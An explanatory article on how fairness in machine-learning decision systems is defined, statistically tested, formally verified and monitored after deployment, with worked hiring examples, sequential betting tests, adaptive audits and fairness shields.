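# Testing and Proving Fairness in Machine-Learning Systems

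## What must be specified before a model can be called fair

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly, and how to tell. Software that learns from past records makes, or helps make, decisions about who gets a job interview, a loan or parole. Scholars debated numerical tests of discrimination in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the debate faded without an agreed way to choose among several competing definitions. It resumed in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that the tool was fair and that ProPublica had made statistical errors.

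Settling a dispute like that requires first defining "fair" in numbers. The simplest case is a classifier that takes in a description of a person and returns yes or no. Suppose an employer uses one to screen job applicants. The employer is worried about a protected attribute, a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the decision should not wrongly depend.

### What goes into a check

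*Fairness Verification* (2024), a lecture from a University of Pennsylvania course on trustworthy machine learning, draws a fairness check as a box that takes a model, a population model and a fairness definition, and outputs "fair" or "unfair". A real check also needs evidence to support its answer.

The model is one exact decision rule, including its cut-off. If an employer later lowers the pass mark, the earlier result no longer applies. The people may be a concrete set, such as last year's applicants, or a population model, which is an explicit probability distribution over the people subject to the decisions. The specification is the exact mathematical statement to check, and it must include the protected attribute, the quantity to compare and the largest gap allowed. The evidence can be a record of past decisions, new runs of the model on sampled people, or a calculation from the model's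 rules.

### One model and two groups

Here is the employer's model at work on 2,000 applicants. "Qualified" means that the person really would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
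| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate: share who are qualified | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate: share of the qualified whom the model selects | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of the unqualified whom the model selects | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |

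The table includes numbers that are usually unknown in practice. An employer learns how the people it hired performed but almost never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so the false negatives and true negatives are usually guesses. Only some of the definitions below need those numbers.

### Definitions that compare groups

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the model says yes, $Y=1$ when the person is qualified, and $G$ for the person's group.

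Demographic parity asks that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The model selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it violates demographic parity. That does not by itself show that the model is unfair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that the definition can rule out even a perfect predictor. In the table, a model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would also select 50% and 20%. The definition is also too weak, because an employer could satisfy it exactly by choosing 500 people from group B, all from among the 800 who are unqualified. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already given similar examples, in which the group rates match but individuals are plainly treated unfairly.

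The four-fifths rule is a looser relative of demographic parity, and it comes from US employment regulation. It compares selection rates as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}} \geq 0.8$$

For group B the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, which is half the minimum under the rule. The model would have to select 400 people from group B to pass while group A stays at 50%, but only 200 people in group B are qualified.

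Four federal bodies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. Under the regulation (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of "adverse impact", and a higher ratio generally is not. A ratio below four-fifths may not count if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 1 of 5 women, the ratio is 0.4, as in the table, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Conversely, selection rates of 50% and 42% pass the rule with a ratio of 0.84, but with 1,000 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce such a gap, so the difference may still count if it matters in practice.

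When a procedure fails the ratio, the Guidelines require the employer to validate it, which means showing with evidence that it relates to job performance. Failing the ratio has never by itself made a procedure illegal. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same requirements might apply to AI hiring tools. Title VII is the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

The rule's legal basis has since weakened. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 2026, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for liability based on unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Even under that reading, statistics can still be used as evidence of intentional discrimination. The Guidelines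 were still in effect at the time. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines from January 2027 but would not bind other agencies. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The calculation will remain usable without the regulation, but anyone who keeps using 0.8 as the threshold will need a reason other than federal guidance. The University of Pennsylvania lecture writes the threshold as a constant $c$ that depends on the field of use.

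Neither demographic parity nor the four-fifths rule looks at who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do. Equal opportunity asks that qualified people in each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

The model satisfies it, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same demand for the unqualified:

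$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The model fails this test because an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of selection in group A and a 5% chance in group B. This gap doesn't matter to someone who cares only whether qualified applicants are selected, but it does matter to someone who counts a mistaken selection as a benefit, because unqualified applicants in group A are four times as likely to receive it.

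Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the people whom the model selected and asks how many of them are qualified:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

The model satisfies this too, at 80% in both groups. The employer can check it without knowing anything about the applicants it rejected. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) gives a stricter version, which also requires rejections to be correct equally often in every group. The model does not meet this version, because 80% of rejected applicants in group A are unqualified (400 of 500), compared with 95% in group B (760 of 800).

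Calibration applies to scores. Many classifiers first compute a score $R$ between 0 and 1 and then say yes above some cut-off. The score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the share who turn out positive equals that score in every group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=g) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g$$

The table contains no scores, so it cannot show whether the model is calibrated. Suppose the model gave a score of 0.8 to everyone it selected and 0.2 to everyone it rejected. Among the selected, 80% are qualified in both groups, which matches their score. Among the rejected, 20% are qualified in group A, which also matches, but only 40 out of 800, or 5%, are qualified in group B, so the model is not calibrated. If it instead gave the rejected applicants in group B a score of 0.05, it would be calibrated, with every decision unchanged.

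So the same model passes equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity, the four-fifths rule and equalized odds, and it may or may not be calibrated. Better engineering cannot always make a model meet all of these criteria, because some of them conflict mathematically when base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect.

The verdicts also depend on who applies. Suppose another town uses the same model, unchanged, and its error rates stay the same, but 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group B are qualified. The model now selects 400 qualified people from group B and 25 unqualified ones (5% of 500), a selection rate of 42.5%. This is 0.85 times the rate for group A, so the model passes the four-fifths rule. Predictive parity, which held before, now fails, because 94% of those selected from group B are qualified, compared with 80% in group A.

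### Definitions that compare individuals

Every group criterion above that concerns decisions can be calculated from eight counts, one for each of the four kinds of outcome in each of two groups. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they don't depend on what information the model has about a person or how it uses that information. A model that applies a different pass mark to each group could produce the employer's table, and so could a model that isn't given applicants' groups. Distinguishing between these models requires a definition stated in terms of individuals.

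Dwork and colleagues supplied the best-known one, individual fairness: people alike in the relevant respects should get alike treatment. They assume a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two people $x$ and $y$, running from 0 for people who are the same for the purposes of the task to 1 for people who are entirely different. The classifier $M$ may use chance, so it assigns each person a probability of each outcome. The condition is

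$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, one natural choice of $D$ is simply the difference between the two chances of a yes. If two applicants stand at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of selection, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Later versions, such as the one in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), multiply the distance by a constant $K$, which sets how quickly treatment may change as people grow less alike.

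Ordinary classifiers have difficulty meeting this condition. A deterministic model gives each person a yes-probability of 0 or 1, so any two people who receive different decisions are at $D=1$, and the condition holds only if they are as different as two people can be. A pass mark of 60, for example, violates the condition under any distance that counts applicants scoring 59 and 60 as close. The framework therefore has the classifier randomise its decisions.

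Whether a model counts as fair then depends on the choice of $d$. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They conceded that justifying access to such a distance is among the hardest parts of their scheme. Hardt and colleagues cited this difficulty in favour of their own criteria, which need the true outcome instead. Neither approach rules out a useless model, since one that rejects everyone satisfies Dwork's condition under any distance, as well as demographic parity and equalized odds.

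Most work on proving fairness uses a narrower condition that avoids the question of distance. Changing only the protected attribute must leave the decision unchanged. If $f$ is the model, $x$ is everything else it knows about the person, and $g$ and $g'$ are any two values of the protected attribute, then

$$f(x,g) = f(x,g') \quad \text{for all } x, g, g'$$

This is Dwork's condition with the distance set to 0 for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and to 1 for every other pair. A computer can check it, but a model can satisfy it simply by not using the attribute. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this view of similarity too permissive, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. For example, a rule might select everyone from one postcode, where 500 of group A's applicants and 200 of group B's live. Changing a person's group on the form alters nothing,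 and the selection rates are still 50% and 20%. Counterfactual fairness is meant to catch such cases. It uses a causal model to trace the effects of changing the attribute itself and work out what the decision would then have been.

### Testing and verifying

A statistical test uses a model's decisions on a sample of people to draw conclusions about everyone the model will face, so it must allow for sampling error. If the employer's 2,000 applicants are random samples from two larger groups, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the selection rate in a sample of $n$ people lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true rate. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, that margin is 4.3 percentage points. The true rate is then at least 45.7% for group A and at most 24.3% for group B, which puts the ratio below 0.54. The tester can report a failure of the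 four-fifths rule with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two estimates has at most a 5% chance of missing by more than the margin. With 50 people per group and the same percentages, the margin grows to 19 points. The ratio could then be anything from nearly zero to above one, so the tester cannot tell whether the model satisfies the rule.

Formal verification establishes by mathematical reasoning that a model satisfies a specification on every input, or over a whole distribution, that the specification covers. Suppose a rule selects anyone who scores 60 or more, and also anyone in group A who scores 55 or more. It violates the narrow form of individual fairness, and showing this requires no sample. An applicant who scores 57 is selected if in group A and rejected if in group B. This pair is a counterexample, a concrete violation that anyone can reproduce. Without the second clause,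 the rule provably satisfies the criterion because group no longer appears in it. Group criteria also require a population model. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 80 in group B, a pass mark of 60 selects exactly 40% of group A and 25% of group B, a ratio of 0.625. The calculation is exact, but its accuracy for a real population depends on the two assumed distributions. A method counts as verification if it is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false specification as true, or does so only with a stated small probability. Some sampling methods therefore qualify. The University of Pennsylvania lecture treats them as verification with a chance of error $\delta$ that more samples can reduce, and exact proof as the case where $\delta$ is zero.

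People who work on fairness disagree about which of these definitions and methods to trust. Advocates of statistical testing hold that unfairness shows up in what a system does to real people, so they want to measure its decisions on samples of them. Those who prove group fairness over a population model want to state the assumptions about the population and then prove bounds on the group rates, because a plain estimate from a sample carries no guarantee. Those who prove individual fairness think each person is owed assurance, so they look for a proof that changing a protected attribute alone can never alter a decision. Proponents of causal definitions argue that no one can identify discrimination from rates or altered inputs without first specifying how the attribute affects the rest of a person's record. Some critics reject the search for a formula altogether, arguing that a system can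 meet any specification and still serve an unjust purpose or institution.

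## The case for testing decisions on samples of people

Supporters of statistical testing focus on the decision an applicant receives, because it matters little to her whether the fault lay with the model, a badly designed form or a recruiter who overrode the score. A tester who counts decisions captures the effects of all three, and needs neither the model's code nor an invented population. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, see this as a reason to trust the method, because a neutral watchdog can check a system without knowing how it works. However, the results are subject to sampling error, which the tester has to measure.

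### Two samples, two verdicts

Suppose the employer's model selects 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 100 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 50%, so the estimated gap is 10 percentage points. A different random sample of applicants would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.0495$$

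A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so here it runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin, 13.6 points instead of 9.7, because it holds for samples of any size, while the formula above relies on an approximation that is good only for large samples.

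A hypothesis test uses the same quantities. The tester assumes that the true rates are equal and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. Here the gap is 2.02 standard errors from zero, so the p-value is about 0.043. By convention, a tester working at the 5% level rejects equality when the p-value is below 0.05.

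Now suppose that a smaller employer selects 12 of 20 applicants from group A and 9 of 20 from group B.

| | Larger employer | Smaller employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 120/200 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Group B selected | 100/200 = 50% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Ratio of rates | 0.83 (passes four-fifths) | 0.75 (fails four-fifths) |
| Gap | 10 points | 15 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.3 to 19.7 points | −16 to 46 points |
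| p-value | 0.043 (significant) | 0.34 (not significant) |

The four-fifths rule and the significance test give conflicting results for both employers, which the federal Guidelines allow for. The larger employer's test result is close to the threshold for significance. A common variant of the test, with a "continuity correction" to account for people being counted in whole numbers, gives a p-value of 0.056, which is not significant. A tester should therefore choose the test before seeing the data.

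Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, want auditors to replace fixed thresholds with significance tests. They prove that the large-sample (Wald) test is valid for demographic parity and extend the result to equal opportunity and other criteria calculated from counts. When any of the four counts (selected and rejected, in the group and outside it) is below 30, they switch to a Bayesian method. It starts by treating every combination of rates as equally plausible, updates on the observed counts, simulates many pairs of rates from the updated distribution and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the gaps. For the smaller employer, this interval runs from roughly 15 points in group B's favour to just over 40 in group A's, so it also includes zero.

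To see how much the choice matters, they trained classifiers on court records and US census data, split each dataset at random 20 times, and compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points. For one small group in the court data, defined by a combination of personal attributes, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of the splits, depending only on which people ended up in the test set. Their test gave the same result in every split. For a large census group, the fixed limit missed a gap of less than 10 points, although there was enough data to show that the gap was real.

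Even with a significance test, someone has to decide how large a gap matters. Ferrara and colleagues count any statistically significant gap as a violation and say that this removes the arbitrary threshold. But the 5% level is itself a convention, and with enough data the test will flag gaps that hardly anyone would object to. With a million applicants in each group, for example, rates of 50% and 49.8% differ significantly.

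### When no gap turns up

The smaller employer might be tempted to announce that its model passed. But its data are compatible with a 46-point gap against group B. Even if the true rates were exactly 60% and 45%, a test with 20 people per group would detect the difference only about 16% of the time. The chance of detecting a real gap is called the power of the test, and a tester can work out in advance how many people it takes to reach a given power. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is about

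$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

Detecting a gap between rates of 60% and 45% takes about 170 people per group. A gap between 60% and 50% takes about 385 per group, and one between 60% and 55% takes about 1,530. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. The larger employer, with 200 people per group, had only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

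To show that a model is close to fair, the tester has to reverse the burden of proof. She states a tolerance, say 5 points, and assumes that the gap is at least that large until the data rule it out. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. A simple, slightly cautious way to run it is to check whether the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within the tolerance. If a model selects 1,000 of 2,000 people in one group and 980 of 2,000 in the other, the interval runs from −2.1 to 4.1 points, so she can conclude that the gap is below 5. For the larger employer, the interval runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points, so she can say that there is a gap but not whether it exceeds the tolerance.

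The reversal also gives companies a reason to collect more data. If "no significant gap" counts as a pass, a company can improve its chances by testing very few people, but a company that must show the gap is within a tolerance will almost never succeed with a small sample.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary test

The 5% error rate applies to a single look at a sample whose size the tester fixed beforehand. Auditors of a live system usually look at the figures every week and want to stop as soon as something seems wrong. Each look is another opportunity for a gap to appear significant by chance. With five evenly spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester who never stops checking is certain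 to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the batches of data, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But by the tenth batch the tester must work at a level of about 0.005%, which requires overwhelming evidence.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the model is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round she sets a stake $\lambda$, then sees one decision from each group, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Her wealth is multiplied by

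$$1 + \lambda(\hat{Y}_A - \hat{Y}_B)$$

With a stake of 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% when the model selects only the person from group A and shrinks by 20% when it selects only the person from group B. If both people get the same decision, her wealth doesn't change. A negative stake reverses the gains and losses.

If the selection rates are equal, no choice of stakes gives her an advantage, because her expected wealth after each round is exactly what it was before. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the model selects only the person from A in 30% of rounds and only the person from B in 20%. With a stake of 0.2, the logarithm of her wealth then grows on average by

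$$0.3 \ln 1.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.010$$

per round. This is compound growth at about 1% a round, and it takes her to a wealth of 20 after roughly 300 rounds. With equal rates of 50%, the same stake makes the logarithm of her wealth shrink by about 1% a round.

The auditor stops and declares the model unfair when the sceptic's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. To see why, suppose the model is fair and the sceptic plans to stop betting once she has 20. Her expected wealth under this plan cannot exceed the 1 she started with. Her wealth is never negative, so if she reached 20 more than one time in 20, her average wealth would be above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20, over any number of rounds, is therefore at most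 5%. This allows the auditor to check after every decision, stop at any time or continue past the planned end.

In practice the sceptic doesn't know the best stake. Chugg and colleagues start her at zero and update the stake after each round with a standard learning algorithm, which moves it towards whichever group has been ahead and caps it at one half in either direction. They prove that if a gap $\Delta$ exists, the expected number of rounds until detection is at most of the order of

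$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2} \log\!\left(\frac{1}{\Delta^2 \alpha}\right)$$

which is close to the best any such test can do.

This freedom makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the larger employer's 200 applicants from each group are paired at random. In a typical pairing, the model selects only the person from A in 60 pairs and only the person from B in 40. Even with a stake of 0.2, the best choice in hindsight, the sceptic finishes with $1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40}$, or about 7.5. That is well short of the 20 needed to reject equality, which the ordinary test rejected on the same data. An auditor who knows that she will look at the data exactly once does better with the ordinary test.

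The method can also allow for a tolerance. The sceptic splits her money between two games, betting in one that A's rate exceeds B's by more than the tolerance and in the other that B's exceeds A's by more than the tolerance. The auditor rejects if the money in either game grows 40-fold. The waiting time now depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a true gap of 10 points and a tolerance of 5, the wait is at least four times as long as with no tolerance. Auditors can also use data collected for another purpose if they weight each person to correct the skew in the sample. If a region has 10% of the population but supplies 40% of the records, each of its records gets a weight of one quarter. Large weights on underrepresented people slow the test down.

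Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, using data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. When they ran one on every new batch without any correction, false alarms far exceeded the intended rate. In the few cases where this was faster than betting, it flagged fair models more than half the time. The instalment method kept false alarms down but usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. They then switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting stayed within its permitted error rate, but the instalment method now sometimes exceeded its own, because a permutation test assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. They deliberately left out other sequential tests, so the experiments show that betting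 has an advantage over repeated ordinary tests but not how it compares with other sequential tests.

### Letting the auditor choose the next case

So far, the auditor has not chosen which people to test. When each case is expensive to judge, for instance because a doctor must read the output, auditors often look at only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the previous results. This makes it hard to say what they have tested, and cases chosen for their difficulty cannot show the system's average performance.

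Zhou and colleagues deal with this by testing two opposing claims. The first is that the model has no failure mode, meaning that every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of the inputs (5% in their experiments) scores at or above a target. The second is that the auditor's search strategy will find a subgroup below the target using at most $m$ cases. Rejecting the first claim shows that a failure mode exists, while rejecting the second means that the system has passed this particular audit.

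Both tests work by betting. Suppose the target is 80% correct answers and the auditor bets that the model achieves only 60% on her chosen subgroup. Each wrong answer multiplies her wealth by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Nine wrong answers in 20 cases multiply her starting wealth by 21.6, enough to reject the claim that the model meets the target at the 5% level. The error guarantee holds however she picked the cases, because if the claim is true, she cannot expect to profit by betting on any subgroup large enough for the claim to cover.

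An audit can end in failure after a couple of dozen cases, but no one can reliably call a pass before the budget of $m$ cases runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the $m$-th case, any valid test of the auditor's claim has a power no higher than its error rate. With a 5% limit on that rate, the chance of correctly announcing a pass early is at most 5%, which an auditor could match by ignoring the data and announcing a pass at random one time in 20. Early results cannot establish a pass because the auditor may still change course. If the budget is 50 cases and the first 49 went well, her strategy may still lead her to the weak subgroup on the fiftieth.

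How much a pass shows depends on the auditor's budget and strategy. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies there is no failure mode only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the strategy is sure to find any failure mode that exists. They tested this on GPQA, a dataset of difficult science questions, by simulating a system that did worse at chemistry. Auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance frequently passed the flawed system. An adaptive auditor, which retrained its prediction of the system's mistakes after each case, found the weakness much more often, and one with prior knowledge of where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases.

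They also audited a language-model tool that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories and worked from numerical summaries of the text, yet it sampled the less accurate categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84).

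The method can miss unfair differences in accuracy between groups because it only looks for subgroups below a fixed floor. A system that is right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for another would pass a floor of 83%.

### Watching a system after release

A deployed system keeps making decisions after an audit ends, and it may change as engineers retrain it or as different people apply. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat each decision about a member of a group as a coin toss, with heads for yes, so the coin's bias is the chance of a yes. The demographic parity gap is then the difference between the biases of two groups' coins. A monitor processes the tosses one at a time and outputs an interval for the bias after each one.

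There are two ways for such a monitor to be right 95% of the time. It is *pointwise sound* if, at any given moment, its interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. It is *uniformly sound* if there is at least a 95% chance that every interval it ever reports contains the true value. The difference resembles that between an ordinary test and a betting test. Over an endless run, a pointwise monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some point. For a coin whose bias never changes, the pointwise margin is the one from Hoeffding's inequality. Cano and colleagues give this uniform margin after $t$ tosses, with $\delta$ as the permitted chance of error:

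$$ \varepsilon_{\text{uniform}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\left(2\ln(\pi \ln t/\sqrt{6}) + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{t}}$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 9.4 points after 1,000 tosses, compared with 4.3 for the pointwise margin. After 10,000 tosses, the margins are 3.1 and 1.4 points. The pointwise margin is enough for a figure in one annual report, but anyone who plans to suspend a system at the first alarm needs the wider one.

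Both margins rely on the bias staying fixed. Cano and colleagues show that without some assumption about how the bias can change, no monitor can provide useful information about fairness in the long run. Their example is a coin that always lands tails up to toss $k$ and always lands heads afterwards. Someone who has seen a million tails can't tell whether $k$ is infinite, which would make the long-run share of heads 0, or just over a million, which would make it 1. In the same way, an employer's model could treat two groups equally for years and then stop selecting one of them after an update. A monitor can always report the record so far without any assumption.

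Milder changes can mislead a monitor too. Suppose a system switches very rarely between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. In the long run heads and tails are equally common, but a monitor designed for a single coin will record a long stretch of mostly heads and report a bias with high confidence. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by assuming that the system is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the monitor cannot observe the full state, it needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting point stops mattering. For a simple rate, the paper's pointwise margin requires more observations than independent tosses would, by a factor of nine times the mixing time. With a mixing time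 of 10 steps, that is 90 times as many. In the paper's lending and college admissions examples, each update took less than a millisecond to compute.

Decisions can also change the people they are about. In 2023, Henzinger and colleagues described a bank that gives eligible applicants from two groups the same chance of a loan. If more borrowers in the poorer group default, their credit scores fall and the gap between the groups widens, even though the bank's policy meets equal opportunity. The researchers' monitor tracks the gap in average scores. The calculation requires the amount by which each event shifts the average. For example, one repayment in a group of $N$ people might add a point to one score and so $1/N$ to the mean. The monitor subtracts these shifts to estimate the group's starting average, then adds them back to get the current one. The method worked well on simulated lending,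 where the rule for updating scores is part of the simulation, but outsiders seldom know the rules behind real credit scores.

### FairMon and app moderation

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people without specialist training set up such monitoring. The user writes a condition, called a trigger, that closely follows the mathematical definition. For demographic parity, a single line makes the tool warn whenever two groups' selection rates differ by more than a set tolerance. The tool can calculate the rates over the full history or a recent window, and it plots them live.

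Raw rates fluctuate when there is little data, so FairMon can pull each rate towards a prior value. The user picks the prior and how many imaginary cases it counts as. In the researchers' earlier monitor for COMPAS, each group started with 50 positives out of 100 imaginary cases. This prevents early false alarms, but it can also hide a real gap. With the same starting values, the smaller employer's rates of 60% and 45% would become 62/120 and 59/120. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 2.5, too small to set off a trigger at 10 points.

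Baumeister and colleagues tried the tool on real decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. They took the Google Play Store's filings for December 2025 and compared how often the store moderated content automatically in different languages. The automated share was above 90% all month for English and Italian. For German, it varied far more, often dropping below 80% and coming close to 100% at weekends. They suggest that the store may have too few fluent human moderators for some languages and rely too heavily on automation in those languages.

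The pattern deserves a follow-up, but it isn't yet evidence of unfairness. The published plot shows daily shares without confidence intervals or the number of decisions in each language. If there were only 15 German decisions a day and the true rate was 90%, chance alone would push the daily figure below 80% about one day in 18. With 1,500 decisions a day, that would almost never happen. The weekend peaks look more like the result of staff schedules than of chance. The comparison covers only how the store reached its decisions, so someone would still have to check whether automated decisions are wrong more often.

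### Correcting decisions as they happen

Some researchers go beyond warnings and let a program, which they call a shield, overrule the model. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields for a fixed number of decisions, say 1,000. The shield receives each person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing it. Its designers calculate in advance which changes will keep the final gap within a set bound at the lowest expected cost. The bound holds even if they misjudged the mix of applicants, although the shield may then change more decisions than necessary.

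These shields do nothing until the bound is at risk, then intervene with full force. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler version that flips decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running gap grows. If a model selects 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and the aim is no gap in the long run, the paper's formula implies that the flipping probability must settle at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The shield then rejects one in 11 of the people the model would have selected from group A, and selects one in 11 of those it would have rejected from group B. Both groups end up with a selection rate of 54.5%. If the groups are equally large, the shield changes 5% of all decisions.

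Cano and colleagues prove that the gap converges to the target and that the chance that it falls outside a wider band shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions. In the simplest setting, with a band of 10 points on either side of the limit, the general bound on this chance drops below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions, so their software calculates the probabilities for earlier decisions exactly. If the model's selection rate is unknown, the shield can estimate it as it runs and still reach the target. If the rate is unknown and keeps changing, a shield that leaves the model any real influence can't guarantee convergence to a target and can only keep the long-run average within a range.

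A shield improves the group figures by changing decisions about particular people. It may let one applicant from group A through and reject an identical one a minute later, for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. Anyone who thinks fairness is owed to individuals will find this hard to accept.

### Small groups and missing data

The most serious objection to statistical testing is that it is weakest for small minorities, who may need it most. They produce little data, and there is even less for combinations such as older women of a particular ethnicity. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a small group's results must be before their test can detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a group of 10. If it rejects 90% of applicants, as many hiring systems might, the group needs at least 35 members, and the model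 must reject all of them.

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. The court data in their study have six categories of race, three of age and two of sex, which makes 36 combinations. A tester who checks each one at the 5% significance level should expect nearly two false alarms even if the model treats everyone equally. Stricter levels prevent this but make it even harder to detect a real gap.

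Testers often don't know who belongs to which group, because the company never asked or the law discourages it from keeping such records. Guessing from names or addresses weakens the test. If the guesses are wrong for 20% of people in each of two equally large groups, and the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 10 points will look like a gap of 6. Detecting it then takes about 2.8 times as many people. If the mistakes depend on the decisions, the measured gap can be too large or too small. The usable sample for testing equal opportunity is smaller still, because it includes only people known to be qualified. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring often depends on sensitive personal data and want to add formal privacy protections to FairMon.

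Defenders of testing have partial answers. A tester can deliberately sample more people from the small group. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 of them, and with selection rates of 60% and 50% the margin of error on the gap is about 22 percentage points. Sampling 200 from each group cuts it to about 10. A betting test can accumulate evidence for years if the gap persists. The adaptive auditor for the clinical notes found weak spots without any labels, but weak spots found this way won't necessarily correspond to race or sex.

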